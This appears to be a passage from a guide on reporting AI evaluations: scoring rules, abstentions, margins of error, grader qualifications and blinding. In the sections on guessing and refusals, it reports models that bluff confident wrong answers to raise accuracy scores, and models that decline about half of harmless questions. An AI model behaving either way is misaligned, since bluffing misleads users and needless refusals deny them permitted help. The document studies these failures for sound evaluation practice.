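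The audit is limited to one family of conferences, and where a paper described several human evaluations, the coders recorded only the first. One person usually coded each paper, though a lead author rechecked 105 papers that others had coded. Some criteria do not apply to every study. An agreement figure, for example, may be unnecessary if annotators settled every case by discussion.

Mei and colleagues also report their own coders' agreement inconsistently. The methods section says the coders agreed on 81% of binary (yes-or-no) questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A later passage, offered to other researchers as a template for good reporting, gives 73% and 0.54. Both sets of figures are imprecise because they come from only five papers, and a kappa of about 0.5 means that coders often disagreed about whether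 a paper had reported something. The most extreme findings are probably accurate, since coders are unlikely to have overlooked many power analyses. The median of 7 could be slightly off if the coders' mistakes tended in one direction.

### Whether the ACL checklist improved reporting

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered a longer period with a different method. They used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. There are more tasks than papers because one paper can use several groups of people for different jobs. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported.

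Papers described the size and source of the workforce much more often than the quality of its work. They reported recruitment for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but training for only 18.7%. The figure for expertise, 86.5%, is inflated because it includes about 1,060 tasks that the language model classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers gave a level of expertise for 78% of the remaining 1,606 tasks.

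Reporting improved on several items after the ACL checklist was introduced, but the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. Between the four years before the checklist and the four years from 2022, the share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with a specific rate of pay rose from 18% to 32%. The checklist has questions on both. The share with a reported total number of annotators also rose, from about 50% to 68%, though the checklist doesn't single out that item. The share with a reported number of annotators per item fell from 69% to 63%.

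The yearly trend is a better test. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a line to the scores from before 2022, extended it, and compared it with the later scores. Reporting had improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. It took a modest step up in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before. They found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement.

So the checklist can't be credited with the gains, since most of them could have come from a trend that was already under way. The slowdown doesn't show that the checklist failed, either. A year earlier, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had introduced the checklist on which the ACL based its own, so some authors may already have changed their habits. The ACL's conferences also adopted the new list at different times. With only four yearly averages before the change, four after it and no comparison group, the data cannot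 separate these explanations. Scores at the three largest conferences became more alike after 2022, so the checklist may have helped the weaker ones catch up, but the scores had been converging before that too.

The language model's accuracy is another limit. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed human answers about as well as two people matched each other (0.606 against 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure). But the researchers had started with 61 papers and dropped those with too many tasks or tasks that were too hard to separate, so the model may do worse on complicated papers. They also found their main sample by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that mention human work there may describe it better than others, so the reporting rates are probably too high.

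The two audits also differ widely on pay. Mei and colleagues found information about it in 29% of papers, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it for 63% of tasks from 2022 onwards. Part of the gap arises because Kunilovskaya and colleagues classed authors who graded their own system's output as unpaid, and so counted pay as reported for those tasks. Neither figure should be read as the rate for the whole field.

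Kunilovskaya and colleagues had no category for blinding, so their audit cannot show whether it became more common. They did find that, throughout the period, researchers who hired people to build a dataset described those people considerably better than researchers who used people to evaluate a model, which is how human judgement is used in model reports.

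## Fixing the scoring rules: sample size, abstentions and exclusions

None of the checklists written for AI deals properly with undecided cases, yet how a developer counts them can change a headline score by several points, and sometimes by far more. Developers also choose which questions to ask, how many to ask, and what score counts as a success. A developer that makes these choices after seeing the grades can pick the options that make its model look better, perhaps without realising it.

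### What to write down before the test

The plan should state the claim, the result that would refute it, the source and number of the questions, and how undecided cases will be treated. "90% accurate" is too vague to serve as the claim. For the hypothetical health model, the developer could write: "More than 85% of the answers that the model gives to adults' health questions are correct by our written key." The claim would be supported if the whole margin of error around the score lay above 85%, and refuted if it all lay below. Any other result would leave the claim unproven.

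STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, covers part of this. For full marks, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer registers its threshold with an outside body in advance. A score under 60%, the level of novices with an undergraduate science degree, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it has them, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Another criterion covers the conditions that would falsify the developer's overall conclusions. But STREAM gives credit for disclosure, so a developer that sets its threshold after seeing the score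 can still get full marks on the threshold criterion if it says so.

The framework behind Evaluation Cards has a stage for decisions made before a test, such as the scoring rules. Reuel and colleagues left such commitments out of the software and expect preregistration systems to hold them. A developer therefore needs to file a dated copy of its plan somewhere it cannot change the plan unnoticed.

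The plan should state where the questions come from, because selection can change a score as much as a better model can. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. The resulting 4,326 questions are useful for comparing models, but GPT-4o's score of 38.2% doesn't mean that it gets most ordinary factual questions wrong.

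### Undecided cases

A case can go undecided for several reasons, and a developer that reports a single total for "excluded" hides which ones applied.

A question may go unanswered because the model says it doesn't know, the model refuses on safety grounds, or a separate filter blocks the question before the model receives it. The rule for counting these cases can greatly change the result. Vals AI, an independent tester, ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when a weaker model answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

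Declining can also be the right response. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a language model answered questions about scripted patients, and the trainee and the consultant who had written the scripts graded the answers. They counted a refusal as appropriate if the script didn't contain the information requested. Developers could check a sample of refusals the same way with little extra work.

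Sometimes the grader cannot judge the answer, perhaps because experts dispute the evidence or the patient left out a crucial detail. STARD requires diagnostic studies to report how they handled unclear results like these. If a developer gives graders a form with only "correct" and "incorrect", unclear cases still occur, but the graders have to guess and nobody can later count how often they did.

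In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers or records a tie. Suppose a new model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if ties count as losses, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if the developer leaves ties out. The developer could therefore truthfully report a win rate above or below 50%, depending on how it treats ties.

Finally, a developer may drop answers on which its graders disagreed. These are rarely a random sample, since graders disagree most about borderline answers. Suppose physicians had disagreed on 50 of the health model's 800 answers, and 30 of those 50 would eventually have been graded correct. Dropping all 50 would raise accuracy from 90% to 92% without any change in the model. Wei and colleagues also dropped SimpleQA questions when two people gave different reference answers. This is less worrying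 because they did it while building the test, so every model faced the same questions.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, removed questions from its factual test because too many models were answering them correctly. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company shows each model's old and new scores together and explains that the scores changed because the questions did, not because the models got worse.

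The scoring rules also need to cover crashes, time-outs and unreadable outputs. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of eleven models, reports unreadable outputs in a separate column of its results.

### The health model's accuracy

The health model declined 200 of its 1,000 questions. Of the 800 answers it gave, physicians graded 720 correct and 60 incorrect, and marked the other 20 "cannot judge". These counts can produce several different percentages.

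| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 720 ÷ 1,000 | 72% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 720 ÷ 800 | 90% |
| Correct, as a share of answers judged | 720 ÷ 780 | 92.3% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Answers given, as a share of all questions (coverage) | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |

The three accuracy figures differ only in the denominator, the set of cases that the percentage covers. The 72% is how often users will get a correct answer when they ask a question, and the 90% is how often an answer is correct when the model gives one. Neither figure can replace the other, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* warns that accuracy among answers "must always be read together with coverage". If a model answered only the 100 easiest questions and got 99 right, its developer could advertise 99% accuracy even though the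 model was no help with the other 900.

The advertised 90% also counts the 20 unjudged answers as wrong. If all 20 were right, accuracy would be 740 out of 800, or 92.5%. The result would therefore fall between 90% and 92.5% however the physicians graded them. This range is worth reporting because it requires no assumption about the missing grades. It is narrow here only because few answers are unjudged, and each extra one would widen it by an eighth of a percentage point.

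### The margin of error

Even when the scoring rules cover every case, 800 answers are only a sample of those the model could give. If the questions are a random sample and independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of answers. For 90% correct out of 800, the margin is about 2 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 88% to 92%. This result supports a claim of "more than 85%" but not one of "at least 90%".

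The developer can solve the formula for the sample size. A margin of error of 2 points around a score of 90% requires about 864 answers. A developer that expects the model to decline a fifth of the questions should therefore ask roughly 1,080 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many answers, or about 3,460.

Related questions make the margin larger. Suppose the developer wrote 100 patient cases and asked eight questions about each. A model that misunderstands a case will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the eighth question adds less information than a question about a new patient would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per case and ρ is the correlation between answers within a case. With eight questions and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier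 is 2.4, so the 800 answers give as much information as about 333 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2 points to more than 3.

One of the model disclosures in STREAM describes 48 multi-part questions with an average of six steps each. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points if the 288 steps were independent, and about 8.5 points if the steps within each question were always all right or all wrong. The true margin would be between the two. A developer should therefore report how the scored items are grouped as well as how many there are.

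STREAM also asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of times the developer ran the test. Developers should state which kind of uncertainty they measured, because repeated runs show only how much the score varies on the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) ran its 6,000-question test ten times on a sample of models and found almost identical scores each time, with a standard deviation below 0.005. This is good evidence that a single run is enough for that set of questions, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other questions.

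The margin of error also doesn't cover mistakes in the answer key. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and then investigated the mismatches. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because they were ambiguous or had two right answers. A similar error rate in the health model's answer key could matter more than the sampling error.

### Zero unsafe outputs in 300

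The formula fails for rare harms. If graders find no unsafe outputs in 300, p is zero and so is the margin, as if the developer had proved that the model never produces unsafe outputs.

It is better to ask how high the true rate could be and still plausibly produce a clean result. If 1% of outputs were unsafe, the chance of 300 safe outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding no unsafe outputs in 300 therefore rules out rates much above 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

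At a million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 unsafe outputs daily. The developer would need about 3,000 cases with no failures to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. One failure in 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

These limits also hold only if the cases are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts would provide much weaker evidence than three hundred independent prompts. "We observed no unsafe outputs" is accurate, but without the number of cases and the upper limit, readers may take it to mean that the model never produces unsafe outputs.

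### How factuality tests score non-answers

Tests of factual knowledge have had to handle abstention more explicitly than most other tests. SimpleQA has three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively. Anything else is "not attempted", including "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up.

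The boundaries between grades change from one version to another, so two reports can both cite "SimpleQA grading" but use different rules. Suppose a model names two footballers, one of them right, and commits to neither. The original rule grades this answer as incorrect because it contradicts the reference, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version, grades it as not attempted. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on model memory, class "incomplete" answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted, so if a question asks for a full date and the answer gives only the year, a grader could reasonably choose either grade. AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8.

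Wei and colleagues' two main measures are correct answers as a share of all questions and as a share of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right and GPT-4o got 38.2%. But Claude left 35% unattempted, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and was right in 44.5% of its attempts. The paper gives 38.0% for GPT-4o's attempts, which must be an error, since leaving out unattempted questions cannot lower the percentage. Readers can calculate the correct figure, 38.6%, only because the paper reports how many answers were correct, incorrect and not attempted.

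A developer that wants a single score can combine the two percentages in an average called an F-score. Wei and colleagues note that a model with a score below 50% can then gain by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. A penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points, though they call the choice of p somewhat arbitrary. With p set at 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right. The health model would then average 0.18 points per question if the 20 unjudged answers counted for nothing, and zero if they counted as wrong.

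AA-Omniscience sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so a model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The lowest attempt rate among those models was 42%, so none came close to declining every question.

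The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, in a setup where a fallback model can step in. Those figures imply that about 12% of all its responses were wrong and 21% were not fully correct, so its hallucination rate would be roughly 57%. A reader could easily mistake that for the share of all its answers that were false.

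### Whether accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly at OpenAI, argues that this encourages models to bluff. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they end up favouring models that guess. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with factual errors.

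Suppose, for example, that the health model guessed at the 200 questions it now declines and got 40 right. Its accuracy over all questions would rise from 72% to 76%, but its wrong answers would rise from 60 to 220. With AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its net score would fall from 66 to 54.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

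Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability q can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. This is above 0 only when q is above L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model given the penalty can use the threshold to decide whether to answer, as students do in exams with negative marking.

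*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer that cared only about accuracy would have rejected the change. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, a version of the same method raised all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

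In another comparison, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6% under the usual instructions. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from its readiness to guess, not from greater knowledge.

This is strong evidence that accuracy alone is a misleading measure. The evidence that leaderboards cause hallucination is weaker, because the experiments show which answers score well, not why developers built their models as they did. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so the incentive cannot be overwhelming. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when asking questions. A model could abstain sensibly when a test states the penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation, so a developer that uses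 stated penalties should also report results without them.

### When refusals look like safety

Refusing can raise a safety score, just as guessing can raise an accuracy score. Suppose a model answers all 500 questions in a test and gives 450 useful answers and 10 unsafe ones. The developer then makes it refuse half of the questions at random. On average, it will give 225 useful answers and 5 unsafe ones. The unsafe rate per question falls from 2% to 1%, but each answer is as likely to be unsafe as before, and the model is useful half as often. A refusal may also do harm if someone needed urgent advice.

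Real models do not abstain at random, and some abstentions improve safety without reducing correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct general description of the subject 38.80% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. But GPT-oss-20B abstained on 55.93% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.40%, which the paper describes as a serious limit on their usefulness.

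Developers should report a safety rate both per question and per answer, and the share of questions the model declined. They should also test how often the model refuses harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as what the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is.

Refusals are even more misleading in a test of dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses every question about pathogens and the developer counts refusals as failures, the model will score zero even if it could have answered them all. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model with its safeguards on can understate how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed them. Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a low score on them would reflect Anthropic's filters more than the model's ability to answer.

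### A disclosure for the health model

The developer of the health model could report its scoring rules and accuracy in one paragraph:

> "Before testing, we filed our analysis plan with an outside registry. We planned to claim that more than 85% of the model's answers to adults' health questions are correct, and to withdraw the claim if the whole 95% interval fell below 85%. We drew 1,000 questions at random from those users had sent us, at most one per user, and asked the model each one once. The model answered 800 and declined 200. Physicians graded 720 answers correct and 60 incorrect, and could not judge 20. As planned, we counted those 20 as wrong in our headline accuracy, which is 90% of answers given (95% interval 88% to 92%). Accuracy is 92.3% of answers judged and 72% of all questions. If all 20 unjudged answers were correct, accuracy would be 92.5% of answers given. We dropped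 no questions or answers, and no test run failed. We did not assess whether the 200 refusals were appropriate."

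## Choosing and describing the evaluators

The health model's disclosure now accounts for every question, but it still describes the evaluators only as "physicians". Other physicians might have scored the same 800 answers differently.

### How much the choice of grader matters

The choice of evaluators can reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts that AI models wrote from prompts. On writing quality, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts about eightfold (an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI text, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI excerpts (an odds ratio of 1.82). A developer could truthfully attribute either result to "human evaluators". Trained readers are the better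 choice for a claim that the model writes to a professional standard, and general readers for a claim that the public will like its work.

Crowd workers can also be more generous than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' ratings of empathy. Their agreement had a median weighted kappa of only 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher ratings, likely in part because they responded more to the writer's apparent intentions than to what the text expressed. A developer that wanted its health model to seem kind could therefore raise its empathy ratings by replacing experts with cheaper crowd workers.

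Experts' judgments also vary with how close a question is to their own work. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) took the 20 questions on which experts and a model had disagreed most, and asked experts to reconsider after seeing the model's answer and any reasoning it gave. Those working slightly outside their specialty deferred to the model more often. The exercise was small, and deferring is sensible when the explanation is right. But a dermatologist grading advice about chest pain may be just as easily persuaded by a fluent explanation that is wrong.

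Two panels of qualified physicians can give much closer results. The junior and senior panels in *ClinConsensus* each judged the same 82,500 rubric decisions. One panel marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the other 54.3%. That gap is small but could move a score across a threshold.

A physician's country affects what counts as a right answer. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, American blood-pressure stages and medicines Japanese patients would not receive. An automated grader then marked answers from 18 models against both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The grader reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it graded again. Average scores moved by only about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. A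 developer that looked only at average scores would miss many verdicts that were wrong for Japan.

Evaluators' social background, as well as their training, can affect how they judge offence or harm. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which demographic variables influenced how offensive people found a text, and other research in which social and political attitudes affected what people labelled as sexist. They recommend reporting such characteristics when the task is subjective. The health model's "unsafe" label is partly subjective, because physicians must decide how much risk is tolerable. A physician whose patients live hours from a hospital might object to "wait and see" advice that a city physician would accept.

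### What to disclose

| Fact | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many people graded, and the largest share that any one of them did | One busy grader's habits can dominate the result |
| Field and level | Specialty, degree or licence, rank, and who checked them | "Physician" covers trainees, specialists and people working outside their field |
| Experience | Median years of practice, with a range or minimum | Trainees and senior staff may apply different standards |
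| Language and country | Languages they can grade in, and where they practise now | Guidelines, medicines and emergency services differ |
| Recruitment | How the developer found them, how many applied and how many it chose | Acquaintances of the developer's staff may be sympathetic graders |
| Training | Length, materials, trial rounds, pass mark and number who failed | Untrained graders may interpret the instructions differently |
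| Time | Median time per answer, and any limit | A rushed grader will miss errors |
| Pay | The rate, and whether it is by the hour or by the item | Payment by the item rewards haste |
| Ties | Employment, shares, earlier contracts and authorship of the report | Graders may favour a company they depend on |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, and how many of them also graded | People easily overlook mistakes in their own key |

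A page of instructions is not enough to train evaluators. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluated AI feedback on fiction, found that its annotators needed training for the specific task. They worked through a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. The researchers checked each annotator's agreement and speed after every batch, removed the work of those who failed these checks, and had other people redo about 360 responses. A developer could also have its graders mark the same trial answers before and after training to see whether the training changed their marks.

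This preparation is expensive. The budget in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) lists 218 hours of human work costing $10,528. Expert calibration and reviewer training accounted for a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money. Developers can save a lot by skipping both, so readers should not assume that training happened when a report doesn't mention it.

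Pay is hard to interpret without the time per item. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, paid $10 for scoring a set of nine texts, which could be generous or poor depending on how long the texts were.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) is a good model for handling ties between evaluators and researchers. Its evaluators were 46 outside contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded, and they were paid $35 an hour. A separate team recruited them and handled all contact with them, so the researchers could not influence them directly. That team could exclude an evaluator only on grounds unrelated to the measures under study, such as failed attention checks. It excluded one, and the paper reports that restoring that evaluator's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

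Smaller teams often can't keep their evaluators this independent, but they can disclose the overlap. *LLM-REVal* (2025) states that three of its 13 annotators were co-authors. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) discloses that five clinician evaluators also contributed to the paper, and that Canvas Medical, whose product supplied the clinical data, funded the clinicians' work. Reporting the result with and without the grades of people who have a stake in it would be even more informative.

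A model report should state who wrote the answer key, because readers will assume that physicians wrote a medical one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) states that its author drafted the criteria from published reviews and that the current version includes no physician's decisions. In Hisada and colleagues' project, two physicians reviewed each case's criteria and graded a model's answer in the same sitting. They presumably understood the criteria well, but their grades don't independently test whether the criteria were sound. When the same people must prepare and judge material, a developer can at least keep them from judging what they prepared. The 28 writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) both produced and judged texts, but none judged their own.

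### Describing a panel without identifying anyone

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, had three experts grade answers about a rare disease of the nervous system. A table gives each expert's department, degree, title, specialty and years of work, and the text names the hospital. Readers can see that all three specialise in neuro-ophthalmology, the right field for this disease. But anyone with the hospital's staff list could probably work out who they are. In a commercial evaluation, being identifiable could discourage a grader from calling a client's model unsafe.

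Summarising the panel as a whole avoids most of this risk. *Primary care quality for older adults* gives the median and spread of its ten panellists' ages and years in practice, and reports that six hold a certificate in the care of older people. But it also mentions that one panellist works mainly in rural areas and that one lives outside Ontario, and a colleague might recognise either.

Developers can reduce the risk by merging any category with fewer than three people and by not publishing combinations such as specialty by country. With a panel of three, publishing the range of years of experience reveals two people's exact figures, so it is safer to write that "all have at least ten years' experience". Developers should also collect no more personal data than they need. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers into gathering sensitive personal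 data without good reason.

Some graders may prefer public credit. *Case-Specific Rubrics* thanks 19 clinicians by name, so outsiders can check their qualifications. The developer should get graders' consent before naming them and should not attach names to individual grades. For specialists in dangerous fields, even a summary may reveal too much, so the developer could show the details only to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues allow for hazardous information.

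### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Those totals do not show how many physicians each country supplied, and one physician who moved from Kenya to the United States could count towards both countries. Despite the international panel, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% of the conversations are in English, with the rest in 31 other languages.

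In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks building regional biases and individual physicians' habits into the test. They want its criteria tied to clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines also differ between countries, but readers can look them up, unlike a physician's unwritten reasons.

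OpenAI also credited physicians by name. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, in Becker's, lists 13 from the company's May 2025 report, each with an American employer. According to the article, many HealthBench physicians also helped to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. A developer should disclose such a tie beside the scores, even though it does not make the physicians poor judges. OpenAI should also state how many of the 262 physicians wrote criteria, how many graded answers and how it chose them.

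GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, from nursing to commercial property. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI required the professionals who wrote the tasks to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The average expert had 14 years' experience, each occupation had at least five experts, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set.

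The paper is much less specific about the people who graded the work. OpenAI brought in "additional occupational experts" to grade, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they met the same requirements as the task writers. Its sections on recruitment and grading also omit the number of graders, their countries and their rate of pay, saying only that the experts were "well compensated". A cost analysis uses a figure of $86 per review, but this comes from national wage data rather than what OpenAI paid. The long list of former employers, including Goldman Sachs and Boeing, doesn't help much because such companies employ people in many different jobs.

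Patwardhan and colleagues report grading time better. Graders spent more than an hour on an average comparison, and an average of 109 minutes when they saw a task for the first time, which is good evidence that they took the work seriously. The paper also explains that OpenAI's researchers picked the best task writers to review other people's tasks. That probably made the tasks more consistent, but it also favoured people who shared the researchers' idea of a good task.

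### "Expert" without a definition

*RAVEL* hired 36 "experts in writing". The minimum qualification was a bachelor's degree, and seven came from engineering subjects, including computer science. Disclosing this was good practice, because the label alone would suggest novelists or editors.

A disclosed panel may also look odd but still be suitable. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, included orthopaedic surgeons among the experts who wrote its reference answers. They are a sensible choice for questions about osteoporosis, but not for questions about pregnancy. Readers can ask which experts answered which questions only because the paper lists their specialties.

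Other claims come with less information about the evaluators. OpenAI published a chart of GPT-5's results on part of HealthBench with the label "Validated by 2+ physicians". A reader could think that at least two physicians had approved each answer, but the physicians had validated the grading criteria. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, an OpenAI employee reports that doctors tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts once, the doctors objected to about 28, whereas a stricter panel that objected to 2% would have objected to about 138. The article does not describe the doctors' specialties or how OpenAI recruited them, so a reader cannot tell how strict they were likely to be.

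### Credentials and grading skill

A distinguished physician can be a careless grader, so details about evaluators' degrees and careers may not show how well they grade. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern, using a task in which people had to work out whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students, for whom English was a second language. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's question about "English language" expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on unchecked claims of expertise than against relying on real qualifications.

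Evaluators' experience may also matter less than people expect. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored students' clinical reasoning against the answers of more and less experienced panels, and the choice of panel made little difference. But few highly experienced physicians took part, and the researchers drew only one sample of each panel size.

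Outsiders can sometimes check a panel's work. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test, with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 were supported by a guideline and 28 contradicted one. A language model did most of the checking, and with an assumed error rate of up to 3%, its mistakes could account for many of the 28 contradictions.

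The best reply to the objection is to report both the graders' credentials and their measured skill. Before the real grading starts, each grader marks calibration items, which are answers whose correct grades the developer has already established. The developer then publishes how well the graders did.

Documentation should report graders' calibration results separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose a health model's true accuracy is 88%, and its graders accept 98% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. They will report an accuracy of 0.88 × 98% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 90%. If nine in ten calibration items were right answers, these graders would score about 95% overall, and readers couldn't tell from that figure how many wrong answers they accept. The calibration set therefore needs plenty of wrong answers. Even with 20 of them, a grader who catches 14 has a margin of error of about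 20 percentage points, so results for the whole panel are more reliable than those for one grader.

Credentials still matter when graders are calibrated, because someone has to decide the correct grades, and readers will want to know who that was. Calibration can also remove useful dissent. If the answer key is wrong about a drug interaction, a grader who knows the right answer will lose marks. Developers should let graders challenge calibration items and should report how many graders failed calibration.

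### A disclosure for the health model

The developer of the health model could add this paragraph to its report:

> "Twelve physicians graded the answers, and none graded more than 12% of them. Seven are general practitioners and five are specialists in internal medicine. All have practised for at least five years (median 14), and we checked their licences. Eight work in the United States and four in the United Kingdom, and all practise in English, the language of the questions. A staffing agency advertised the work and chose 14 of the 31 applicants by specialty and availability. They had three hours of training and two trial rounds on answers from outside the test. Two then failed our calibration test and graded nothing. The twelve spent a median of six minutes on each answer, with no time limit, and earned $130 an hour whatever grades they gave. None is our employee or shareholder, but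 three had done paid work for us in the previous three years. Five other physicians, three of them our employees, wrote the answer key and set the correct grades for the calibration test. That test had 60 answers, half of them wrong. The twelve accepted 97% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. To protect the graders' privacy, we report no characteristic that fewer than three of them share."

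## Blinding the graders

The health model's developer has now described its twelve physicians, but it has not said what they knew while grading. That knowledge could have swayed their grades.

### What to hide

| What the developer hides | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The model's name and developer | Favouring a client or a well-known brand |
| Whether a person or a model wrote the answer | Marking the same text up or down because of its source |
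| The result the developer hopes for, and any pass mark | Settling borderline cases in the developer's favour |
| The model version, prompt or test condition | Expecting the newer version to do better |
| Other graders' scores | Copying a colleague, which also inflates agreement |

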